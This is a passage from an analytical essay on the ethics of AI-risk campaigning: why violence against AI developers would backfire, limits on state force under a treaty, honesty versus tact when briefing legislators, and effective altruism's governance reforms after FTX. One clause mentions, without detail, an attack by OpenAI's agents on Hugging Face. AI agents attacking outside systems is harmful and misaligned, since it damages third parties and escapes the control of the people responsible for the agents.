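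This is persuasive if delay is worthless, but many people who worry about AI think delay is valuable. Dario Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Someone who agrees with him needs another reason to think violence would fail, and one is that it would damage cooperation. *You can't trust violence* argues that terrorism would discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to suppress dissent. It would also lead governments to treat AI as a security matter, which would make public oversight and international agreements harder.

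As with fraud, high stakes multiply the harm an attack does as well as its benefit. Suppose a treaty would cut extinction risk from 50 to 10 per cent. An attack that lowered the treaty's chances by one percentage point would add 0.4 percentage points to the risk. To break even, the attack would have to cut the risk by as much in some other way, and replacement staff and rival companies would undo most of what it achieved.

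Research on political movements mostly supports this pessimism about violence. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, 2011) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (Max Abrahms, 2006) studied 28 groups that the United States had designated as terrorist organizations and found that they achieved only 7 per cent of their policy goals.

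Movements may turn to violence when they are already likely to fail, so these figures don't show that choosing violence halves a movement's chances. None of the campaigns Chenoweth and Stephan studied was trying to stop a technology. One reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* also suspected publication bias, since few researchers want to write a paper showing that violent protest works.

Some evidence points the other way. The sociologist Doug McAdam told Clare Duffy that radical outbursts can make a movement's moderates more credible. In two online experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that people supported a moderate group more when a radical group in the same movement used tactics such as property destruction, because the moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison. But the experiments measured attitudes after people read short descriptions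 that clearly distinguished the two groups. After the attack on Altman's home, online commentators called the suspect a PauseAI activist, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence. If the public doesn't distinguish moderates from radicals, the moderates can't benefit from the contrast. Moderates also need governments and companies to cooperate with them, and a poll wouldn't measure how an attack affects that cooperation.

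The claim that no peaceful course would do as well looks weak in 2026, when more than a thousand AI company employees had signed a letter asking for help to slow down and several company leaders had endorsed the idea. The Dossier asks what believers will do if all such efforts fail. But someone has to judge that they have failed, and a frightened person acting alone is badly placed to do so. PauseAI argues in its own defence that without organized peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone with nobody urging restraint.

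A critic can still object that a utilitarian's opposition to violence depends on these facts. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that violence would be immoral even if it were effective. He adds that people stress its ineffectiveness because that is the less obvious point, not because they would otherwise approve. This is a fair defence of most of them. It doesn't apply to a naive maximizer, whose only objection to violence is that it wouldn't work, and who might one day find a violent plan she expects to succeed.

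### Force used by states

Critics often treat Yudkowsky's proposed treaty as a call for violence because he wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He answers that lawful force differs from private violence because people can predict it and avoid it by following the rules a government has announced. Nobody can know how to stay safe from private individuals who use force whenever they think their cause justifies it. He concedes that laws can be unjust.

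Unlike a lone attacker, states can also inspect a data centre before deciding whether it is dangerous, negotiate with its owner, and apply the same rule to every country. Yudkowsky thinks private violence is useless mainly because other developers would take over the work, and a treaty that worked everywhere would prevent that. Courts and legislatures can correct a government that has misjudged the danger, though they have much less control over a war.

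But legal authority doesn't make a government's expected-value calculations reliable. Yudkowsky considers a case in which North Korea, which has about 50 nuclear weapons, builds an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips. He would have the treaty's members warn North Korea and then, if diplomacy failed, destroy the data centre with conventional weapons. He doubts North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons, but thinks fear of this shouldn't stop the treaty's members.

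Suppose the strike has a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear exchange that kills 100 million people, an expected loss of 5 million lives. If the data centre adds one percentage point to the risk of human extinction, destroying it saves 80 million living people in expectation. If it adds a hundredth of a point, destroying it saves 800,000, and the strike does more harm than good. But a government that also counts Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives will calculate that even the smaller risk means an expected loss of a trillion lives, and will attack in both cases.

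The treaty's members would therefore need limits that don't depend on each government's own estimate of the stakes. They could agree in advance on what counts as a violation, how strong the evidence must be, and which inspections and sanctions must come before any attack. They could also require several governments to approve the use of force.

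## Honesty, exaggeration and concealment about AI risk

Governments are unlikely to agree on rules for bombing each other's data centres until somebody convinces them that AI could kill everyone. A naive maximizer will exaggerate the danger to one official and play it down to another if she thinks this makes a treaty most likely. Most people who campaign about AI risk reject outright lies, but they disagree about whether nearly any other misleading tactic is acceptable.

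### Five ways to influence a belief

Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction and that companies should stop building more powerful systems. She is briefing a legislator about a bill that would only require those companies to publish safety reports.

An advocate who thinks AI could kill everyone has ten minutes to discuss an AI bill with a legislator. If he asks whether she thinks AI could kill everyone and she says no, she is lying. She could mislead him just as well with true statements, by answering that most AI systems are harmless and that the bill lets companies keep innovating. If he never asks and she never mentions extinction, she is withholding her view. If she tells him that AI will certainly kill his grandchildren, she is exaggerating. Exaggerating on purpose is a kind of lying, but people also do it without noticing, by repeating a worst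 case until it feels like a forecast. If she tells him about extinction but spends nine of the ten minutes on lost jobs, she is choosing what to emphasize, which is unavoidable in a short meeting.

Withholding information is the hardest of these to judge. The researchers Huppert and Levine, whose work Chicago Booth describes, define dishonesty as communicating in a way that fosters false beliefs in others, and they count dodging as dishonest. The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis, quoted in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, say that not every failure to reveal the whole truth is deception. *On Lies and Liars* mentions a reader who reasoned that leaving things out isn't lying, because witnesses swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as "the truth". The reader may be right about the word "lying", but the oath also shows that people in some roles owe their audience more than an absence of lies.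 A legislator who consults an expert on AI expects to hear about the danger that most worries the expert.

### Schneider's double bind

In 1989 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider described a similar dilemma to *Discover* magazine. He said scientists have a duty to tell the whole truth, including every doubt and caveat, but also want to reduce the risk of disaster. That takes public support and media coverage, he said, so they have to offer frightening scenarios and say little about their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind". He said each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

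Schneider's critics usually left out that last line. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon quoted him in a physics newsletter as saying "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", which he had never said. Simon told the editor about the error only after the issue had gone to print. Schneider explained that he had been complaining about interviews too short for caveats, not recommending exaggeration. His full remarks mostly support that explanation, though his talk of a balance does suggest that a scientist might give up some honesty to be more effective.

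His remedies don't require that. He advised scientists to find metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to write longer articles and books where people who have heard the short version can look up the doubts. He also wanted them to separate the scientific questions of what could happen and how likely it is from the question of what to do, which depends on values. And he wanted them to say which of their probabilities are subjective. Almost every published probability of extinction from AI is subjective in his sense.

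### The case for tact

Some campaigners fear that officials will stop listening if they mention extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives psychological reasons to expect the public to react the same way. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced.

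Some information is also dangerous in itself. A tester who finds a way to make a model explain how to build a biological weapon should tell the developer and not publish the method. She can still say openly that she is withholding it and explain why.

Coalitions are another reason for tact. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on a June survey of 1,007 likely American voters, finds that most prefer measures for deploying AI safely to either a ban or no rules. A campaigner who wants a ban may reasonably support those measures as the best she can get. One commenter on the EA Forum compared this to wanting a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigning for $15 because it could pass. Supporting the measures is honest as long as she doesn't hide elsewhere that she would prefer a ban.

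### The case for saying everything

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture attacked this kind of tact. They had met many people who privately thought that all progress towards human-level AI should stop but publicly backed milder measures, including responsible scaling policies like Anthropic's.

Leahy and Alfour argued that anyone who hides a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever their motives. They added that hiding beliefs this way harms people who speak plainly. Others kept telling them that hardly anyone in AI safety wanted to stop AI development. This seemed true only because people who agreed with Leahy and Alfour had kept quiet.

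They also argued that someone should be honest even if she thinks honesty makes doom more likely. This treats honesty as a side constraint, but most of their supporting reasons concern consequences: lies mislead potential allies, junior staff copy leaders who lie, and open statements attract support.

Paul Christiano, whom the essay singled out, replied that he had never hidden his views. He said he often pointed out that the risk would be lower if developers agreed to build AI later and more slowly, though he usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thought the essay attributed a belief to people who didn't hold it. Many of them expected regulation short of a pause to bring the risk below 10 per cent, and many doubted that a pause in building larger models would help much if chips and algorithms kept improving. Eric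 Neyman, who worked with Christiano, objected that it is almost impossible to keep discussing a question with someone after accusing them of bad faith.

These replies make the charge of lying look unfair, at least to Christiano. But Greenblatt agreed with Leahy and Alfour that AI safety organizations should state their views clearly, and he called it "sketchy" to avoid saying true things in order to look respectable and gain power. OliviaJ describes in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* once making much the same complaint as Conjecture, then becoming more sympathetic to people working with government after moving to Washington.

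Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a friendlier argument for candour in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He writes that listeners treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. He recalls urging the other guests at a dinner to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest fear anyone raised was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that this could start within three years.

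Soares also thinks that modest requests can arouse suspicion. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. A politician who hears that AI might kill everyone may wonder why its critics are asking only for annual reports. One of the bill's drafters told Soares that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares concluded instead that politicians had never understood that the bill was about extinction, since they talked about competition with China and protecting established companies. He concedes that he and the drafter each read the same events as support for what they already believed.

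His other evidence was the early reception of the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. But most of the elected officials and AI workers they asked declined to comment. The praise shows that a blunt message doesn't put off every serious reader, but not how the same readers would have responded to a more cautious book.

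Someone who withholds her view for strategic reasons relies on a forecast of how people will react, which she wouldn't need if she simply said what she thinks. *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window* (the Overton window is the range of opinions people treat as acceptable) argues that nobody can make such forecasts precisely enough, partly because many other people are trying to influence the same public.

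Exaggeration also becomes riskier with repetition. If each exaggeration has a 5 per cent chance of discovery, a campaigner who makes forty has an 87 per cent chance of being caught at least once. Exaggeration harms honest colleagues too, because once legislators learn that campaigners usually triple their estimates, they will treat an honest estimate of 20 per cent as about 7 per cent.

### Evidence on whether candour works

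ControlAI, a campaign group, briefs legislators bluntly about the risk of human extinction from AI. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports on its meetings with British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. One in three agreed to support the campaign publicly, although people had told the group at the outset that legislators would never accept such strong wording. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports more than 160 meetings and 125 supporters by May 2026. Nearly half of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. About three staff did this work in 16 months, while Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians.

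Most of these figures come from the campaign itself, and lgonza belongs to a group that collaborates with it. The politicians had also agreed to a meeting, and nobody tried a milder pitch on a similar group. The statement they signed is less blunt than the briefings. It says that Nobel laureates, scientists and company leaders have called extinction risk a global priority and that superintelligent AI would compromise security, and it calls for binding regulation. A politician could sign it without expecting AI to kill anyone. The campaign is good evidence that many politicians will listen to talk of extinction, but weak evidence that candour works better than tact.

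ControlAI also asks for different things in different countries. In the United States, where Leahy is now its director, it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages supporting legislation to prohibit superintelligence. It asks British politicians only for regulation. This is a compromise much like campaigning for the $15 minimum wage, and it is honest for the same reason, since the group is open about wanting more.

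Tests of messages on the public have produced different results. In 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least mobilizing theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women recorded their reactions to messages on a dial. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), recommends starting with present harms, then discussing the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and ending with catastrophe. Both results are about which subject to raise first, so neither is a reason to hide the others.

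At a Harvard book talk in March 2026, Soares argued for about 13 minutes that AI could cause human extinction, then answered counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from wide bands. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people didn't change their answer. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

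The survey had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. It also measured persuasion, not accuracy. In 2023 AI researchers gave a median answer of 5 per cent to a similar question, although it didn't ask them to assume that companies would go largely unchecked. If Soares is too pessimistic, his talk left the newcomers with less accurate beliefs and more confidence in them.

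A short text can have similar effects. In a pilot by Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks, and 79 per cent then said they were more concerned. But dramatic messages may be little more persuasive than plain facts. In a randomized trial about climate change, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) found that neither of two narrative messages increased support for climate policy or donations significantly more than a factual report did.

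Many campaigners worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and colleagues published five experiments, one of them run on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Adding a numerical range to a statistic reduced trust only slightly, while a vague statement that the figure might be higher or lower reduced it more. A researcher who puts the risk of an AI disaster at 5 to 40 per cent may therefore lose less trust than she fears, though the experiments tested published facts and figures rather than claims about an unprecedented disaster.

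Failed warnings can do more damage. In a study of American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent, presumably because people had stopped taking warnings seriously. In AI, critics often cite GPT-2 as a failed warning. OpenAI declined to release the full language model in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A precaution can be reasonable even if the danger never appears, but it is easier to defend later if those who took it said at the time how likely they thought the danger was.

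### Charges against campaigners

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is an obvious target for such critics. It sounds certain, and it omits the book's condition that the superintelligence is built with anything like present methods and understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares write that, under that condition, they do not mean the claim as hyperbole.

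Reviewers disagreed about whether the book justifies its title. Clara Collier, in the magazine *Asterisk*, and Will MacAskill both thought it relied on a sudden leap in AI's abilities without properly arguing for one. Scott Alexander, a blogger who is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, was more sympathetic. If the critics are right, the title overstates the case, but it isn't a lie, because Yudkowsky and Soares evidently believe it.

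MIRI has put the point more carefully elsewhere. In a written statement to the US Senate, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, called extinction "the most likely outcome" of building smarter-than-human AI before anyone knows how to align it with human aims, and said that present-day systems pose no existential threat. "Most likely" leaves some chance of survival, which the book's title does not, so someone who sees only the cover gets a more certain message than a senator who read the statement.

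ControlAI is a clearer case of concealment. In October 2023 it was an anonymous campaign against responsible scaling policies, and it drove a truck around Parliament Square showing a video of Christiano. According to commenters on Leahy and Alfour's essay, on 18 October its website didn't show who ran it, but it later listed Andrea Miotti of Conjecture as director. Anonymity can protect political speakers from retaliation, as one commenter argued, but people connected with Conjecture were demanding openness from everyone else that same month.

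### Charges against companies

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for some were worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

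Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that the provision should not have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. *Vox* then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that contained such provisions. OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms and released most of them from the ban on criticism.

The documents prove that the company used money to keep people silent and tried to keep the arrangement secret. Until they became public, outsiders who noticed that few former employees criticized OpenAI had no way of knowing that many weren't free to. Altman's signature makes his account of what he knew harder to believe, but the documents don't prove he lied, since executives sign papers they haven't read closely.

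The dispute about Anthropic rests on weaker evidence. In March 2023 the company wrote that it generally didn't publish research on making AI more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. It also said it had held back an early version of Claude in 2022 and released it once the gap with other public systems had narrowed. In March 2024 it launched Claude 3 and advertised that its best model beat competitors on most of the common tests. Some people who had talked to the company's leaders, reportedly including the investor Dustin Moskovitz, had come away believing that Anthropic's releases would not push the frontier forward, and they felt misled.

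This assurance doesn't appear in any known public document, unlike the pause pledge, which Anthropic published and later openly dropped. The public record doesn't settle whether Amodei broke a promise, described his intentions and then changed his mind, or was understood to be making a firmer commitment than he gave. If he knew that listeners had misunderstood and let it pass because their support was useful, he misled them without saying anything false. An investor or recruit relying on such an assurance should ask for it in writing.

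### Whether the audience would object

A speaker who isn't sure whether her tact has become deceit can ask whether her audience would object if it knew how she had chosen her message. Suppose a researcher who thinks companies should stop AI development altogether asks a legislator to support a modest bill requiring annual reports. If he later heard her full view in an interview, he would probably feel that she had let him think annual reports were enough. She can avoid this by telling him that she would go much further but that the bill would help.

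Voters would probably not mind learning that campaigners mention jobs before extinction because the argument is easier to follow in that order. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend mobilizing people around everyday concerns to create demand for measures that reduce AI's larger risks, which comes closer to failing the test. They published this plan, but a mother who joined a campaign to protect children from chatbots could fairly object if its organizers cared little about chatbots and never told her what they were really worried about. OpenAI's exit agreements clearly fail the test, because anyone weighing a former employee's silence would want to know that the company had made silence a condition of keeping the shares. Withholding instructions for a biological weapon passes, since nearly everyone would accept a general rule against publishing them.

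The test applies only when the audience has some claim to the truth, which secret police looking for a hidden family don't have. It also doesn't reveal sincere overconfidence. Yudkowsky and Soares could explain how they chose their title, and a reader might accept that they were honest but still think them far too certain. A speaker who answers on the audience's behalf will also tend to give the answer that suits her, so the researcher would do better to describe her plan before the briefing to someone who has worked for a legislator and doesn't care whether the bill passes.

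## Effective altruism's norms and institutions after 2022

Two of effective altruism's founders had warned against doing wrong for a good cause before the fraud at FTX became public. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord told people worried about existential risk never to abandon their integrity, even if the stakes were high and others were slow to act. He wrote that one person who did so "could stain the whole cause". Will MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that naive calculations in favour of harmful acts are almost never correct in practice. His book came out about three months before FTX collapsed, but the idea was old, and Sam Bankman-Fried had already come across it.

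### Why the warnings were not enough

Before Bankman-Fried founded FTX, someone shared on Facebook Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on why ends don't justify means among humans. Bankman-Fried commented that this was obvious and asked why anyone would bother to share it. MacAskill tells the story in Clearer Thinking's interview *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF/FTX scandal* (2024). If Bankman-Fried meant what he wrote, he agreed with the rule and broke it anyway, so repeating it more often would probably not have helped.

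MacAskill also doubts that Bankman-Fried decided to commit fraud by weighing its costs and benefits. He had wondered whether the trial would reveal such an analysis, but the details he learned didn't look like a plan. He found a better explanation in *Why They Do It*, a study of white-collar crime by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School. Soltes argues that such criminals often act with little thought and don't regard their actions as fraud. Their victims are far away, and nobody nearby objects. Warnings about bad calculations do little to stop people who act this way, although MacAskill still thinks that Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk played a part.

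The warnings also didn't help anyone else spot the fraud. Several people had left Alameda after an early dispute, complaining that Bankman-Fried was reckless. By 2021, most of those MacAskill still talked to thought they had misjudged Bankman-Fried or that he had matured, and one kept most of his life savings on FTX. In early 2022, about 40 people on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that FTX would default on customers' funds that year at 1 per cent. That September, MacAskill asked Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, whether anything was wrong with the company. Singh, who later pleaded guilty, said no. MacAskill now thinks he is too ready to believe people he sees as on his side.

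### How far to trust other members

In a reassessment published in early 2023, Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, decided to stop acting on his assumption that effective altruists were more trustworthy than average. He still thought the typical member was probably more trustworthy. But he now believed that more than 1 per cent of members were dangerous, meaning ambitious and also reckless, deceptive or self-deluded, and that the others were no better than average at recognizing them. If 1 per cent of potential recruits are dangerous and an organization can't tell which, it has about an even chance of employing at least one by the time it has 70 staff.

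Todd blamed personality more than philosophy. He worried most about what he called "aggressive optimizing", which is great confidence in one's own view combined with a willingness to break important norms to act on it. He suggested that the movement should be less welcoming to proud, gung-ho utilitarians, because he thought they were more likely to have this trait. Some readers objected that people have used almost every ideology to excuse abuses. Todd replied that environmentalists don't usually claim that the environment is all that matters, or that lying for its sake is acceptable in principle. He identified a real difference between the theories, but it is weak evidence about the people who hold them, because many utilitarians have firmer rules against lying than their theory requires.

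Todd kept his earlier view that small donors can be close to risk-neutral if they can't do much damage. He was still happy for software engineers to donate part of their salaries, but became more sceptical of encouraging people to become billionaires for charity. That path may attract dangerous maximizers, it gives one person a great deal of influence, and its best-known example had ended in fraud. He also thought that 80,000 Hours and similar groups might talk more about living an ethical life in general and less about consequences alone.

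MacAskill reached a similar conclusion about how the movement presents itself. He told Clearer Thinking that it had stressed its distinctive idea, doing as much good as possible with one's time and money, and treated side constraints as an afterthought. He wanted it to lead with honesty, cooperation and humility. He said he had once put his credence in utilitarianism at about 3 per cent, which surprises people who assume the movement's leaders are all utilitarians.

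### Character or governance

In February 2023 Ord opened one of the movement's main conferences with a talk on why character matters. Many online commenters admired the talk, and one liked that character was something everyone could work on. Others thought he had missed a chance to discuss governance. One pointed out that nobody tries to prevent crime just by encouraging people to be good, and was surprised that the movement's leaders had held no substantive public discussion of reform. Ord commented that he didn't consider character the most important improvement and was excited by suggestions for better governance. He had chosen character because few people were discussing it and he knew the subject.

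MacAskill sided mostly with the critics. He argued that judgements of character are unreliable and that opinions of Bankman-Fried in 2021 would have been mixed. Bankman-Fried had seemed strikingly honest to him because he said things in public that were damaging to himself, such as comparing many cryptocurrency products to Ponzi schemes. MacAskill also cited research by Ben West, which found that 1 or 2 per cent of companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator turned out to be fraudulent. This suggested that fraud was more common than MacAskill had thought.

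Suppose 20 of 1,000 founders would commit fraud if they could, and a careful character check flags 70 per cent of them and 10 per cent of the others. The check catches 14 dangerous founders and misses six, but it also flags 98 harmless ones, so seven out of eight people it flags are innocent. Independent auditors and a strong board could restrain all 20 without anyone having to identify them.

MacAskill's interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, replied that some traits might make a person five or ten times more likely to commit a major fraud. MacAskill thought this was probably true, but doubted that anyone could measure those traits well enough. Screening and oversight can work together, since a known history of dishonesty is a good reason not to hire someone even if the auditors are excellent. A board also needs enough support to enforce its decisions, and OpenAI's directors lacked that support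 when they removed Sam Altman.

MacAskill applied the same lesson to AI. He thought that oversight and incentives matter more than having developers who take the risks seriously in charge, which some people consider most important, though he agreed that it matters. Todd also became more sceptical of plans that depend on well-placed people at AI companies making the right decision at a crucial moment. Both views weaken a company's argument that outsiders should accept its place in the race because its founders are careful.

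### What Effective Ventures changed

The best-documented reforms took place at Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one British and one American, that legally housed about a dozen projects. The projects included 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports local groups, and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income. Zachary Robinson became chief executive of the American charity in January 2023. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, Robinson (2024) reports that neither charity had a chief executive before FTX collapsed, so volunteer board members made the main decisions for projects with a combined budget of over $100 million. He also reports that in mid-2022 the charities had one in-house lawyer, who had just started, and that some projects had spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet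 paid.

Two trustees of the British charity also had roles in Bankman-Fried's philanthropy. Nick Beckstead ran the FTX Foundation, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to its Future Fund. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry on 19 December 2022 and published its findings on 22 May 2024. In *Charity Inquiry* (2024), it concluded that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently after the collapse, and it found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over FTX's money. But the charity had not required new trustees to disclose possible conflicts until October 2022, had given them no formal training on the subject, and had not followed its own financial procedures as its income grew. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report as having "found no wrongdoing", which is a fair summary of the trustees' conduct but understates the weaknesses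 in the charity's controls.

Robinson announced in Effective Ventures' *EV updates* on 13 December 2023 that the two charities had paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. According to the Charity Commission, the British charity returned $4,246,503 of this, so the American one paid about $22.5 million.

Effective Ventures had also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. By September 2023 the firm had conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and it found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. Jason Halperin, a former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, confirmed that Robinson had described the results accurately. Effective Ventures did not publish the details, to protect witnesses' confidentiality and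 its own legal privilege.

Rebecca Kagan, who resigned from the Effective Ventures board over its handling of FTX, said that some of the movement's leaders had missed or ignored warning signs, which people can do without knowing of any crime. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership* quotes her call for an outside investigation with public results. Robinson thinks one would probably fail because witnesses have legal and personal reasons to keep quiet, and an investigator who promised them anonymity couldn't publish enough to convince sceptics. The Mintz investigation and related work had already cost more than $750,000 in legal fees. Robinson's argument about witnesses is strong. He also doubts that an outsider could reach conclusions the movement would find compelling, partly because its standards of evidence are "unusually high". That claim about standards is hard to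 reconcile with the lesson Todd and MacAskill drew, that effective altruists shouldn't think of themselves as exceptional.

Both boards have since replaced all their members, and they now give more weight to operational experience and integrity when choosing new ones. Board members complete forms about possible conflicts of interest and have to declare any when they vote. Staff can report concerns anonymously to the boards, though Effective Ventures doesn't promise whistleblowers absolute confidentiality. Effective Ventures also checks the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000. Robinson admits that these checks would probably not have exposed FTX, because the screening service relies mainly on existing legal cases and published reports. Detecting the fraud would have taken at least an expert financial audit.

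In November and December 2022, Effective Ventures also required staff and board members to get central approval for any public statement about FTX. Its lawyers had warned that such statements carried serious legal risks, and they strongly advised against letting MacAskill publish his account. The policy wasn't secret, unlike OpenAI's exit agreements, because a spokesman had described it online that November. But Robinson thinks the charities should have explained it better. He believes the policy made it much harder for the movement to understand what had happened and reduced trust in its leaders, though he is still unsure whether adopting it was a mistake.

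### Breaking up the group

The December 2023 announcement also began the break-up of Effective Ventures. When one project accepted money from a fraudster, all the others had shared the legal risk, including some with no interest in discussing FTX. Giving What We Can became independent on 31 August 2024, and 80,000 Hours (2025) had done so by the following May. In early 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism was the last remaining project, and it planned to leave by mid-year.

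Separate charities are less exposed to one another's lawsuits, but they don't necessarily scrutinize one another more closely. The new board members at 80,000 Hours included the Centre for Effective Altruism's chief operating officer and a former manager of 80,000 Hours' advisers who worked at Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder. Robinson recognizes that people who know the movement well make better-informed trustees but are also more likely to have friends, former employers or funders among the organizations they deal with.

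### Trust and recovery

In December 2022 Rethink Priorities surveyed effective altruists and found that their satisfaction with the movement had fallen by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale. More than 30 per cent said they had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures, although most still trusted its organizations. The damage was harder to see outside the movement, partly because, as Todd noted at the time, most people had never heard of effective altruism.

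The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* reports that engagement with its programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025. It also cites research by Rethink Priorities from early 2025, in which people familiar with effective altruism mostly viewed it favourably, about as much as a year earlier. These figures suggest that the movement has stopped shrinking, but they are weak evidence of whether it has regained the trust it lost. Members who lost faith may have left, and a comparison of 2025 with 2024 can't measure the effect of a scandal in 2022.

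In August 2024 the centre also recommitted itself to promoting effective altruism's principles rather than any single cause. It named four: caring about the scale of a problem, impartiality, recognizing trade-offs, and a "scout mindset", or wanting to see things as they are. None of these principles restricts the means a person may use. The movement's main website does ask for honesty and integrity and rejects the idea that the ends justify the means. But a person can easily learn the four principles without these limits, which is close to the problem MacAskill had described.

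In a 2025 essay, MacAskill argued that effective altruism should help society prepare for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work, rather than fade away or return to its older causes. That preparation would include addressing the dangers of concentrated power and the question of what people would owe to digital minds. Members who take his advice will often work close to the companies building the technology, and some of those companies' staff may soon fund the work.

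### Money from Anthropic

Ord recalled that FTX's arrival had roughly doubled the money committed to the movement's causes. In early 2023 Todd estimated that the available capital had fallen by about two-thirds since the previous summer. Open Philanthropy then raised its standards so far that about 45 per cent of its recent longtermist grants would no longer have qualified. The movement again relied heavily on Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Centre for Effective Altruism lists overdependence on a single funder among the risks it wants to reduce.

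Donations from Anthropic's staff could reduce that dependence but create a new one on Anthropic. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. Nobody knows how much of this will go to effective altruist causes, but shares are easier to sell once a company is publicly traded.

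Suppose these causes receive $1 billion a year, with $800 million from one funder, and Anthropic's shareholders add $2 billion. The original funder's share falls from 80 to 27 per cent, but two-thirds of the money now depends on one company. If its shares lose half their value, the total falls by a third. Having hundreds of separate donors provides little protection, because their wealth comes from the same company. Moskovitz isn't fully independent of it either, as he was an early investor.

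Refusing the money would mean losing funding that small donors can't easily replace. Todd calculated in 2023 that one billionaire gives about as much as 5,000 Google engineers who each donate 30 per cent of their income. He thought the whole movement had fewer people than that.

In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), Émile Torres, a former sympathizer who now calls the movement a dangerous cult, describes Anthropic as basically an effective altruist organization. Torres expects its public offering to bring the movement billions of dollars and finds that prospect alarming. Torres notes that when the movement was last rich, its leaders praised Bankman-Fried's modest life while he lived in a $35 million penthouse, and Effective Ventures bought a large manor house near Oxford for $18.5 million.

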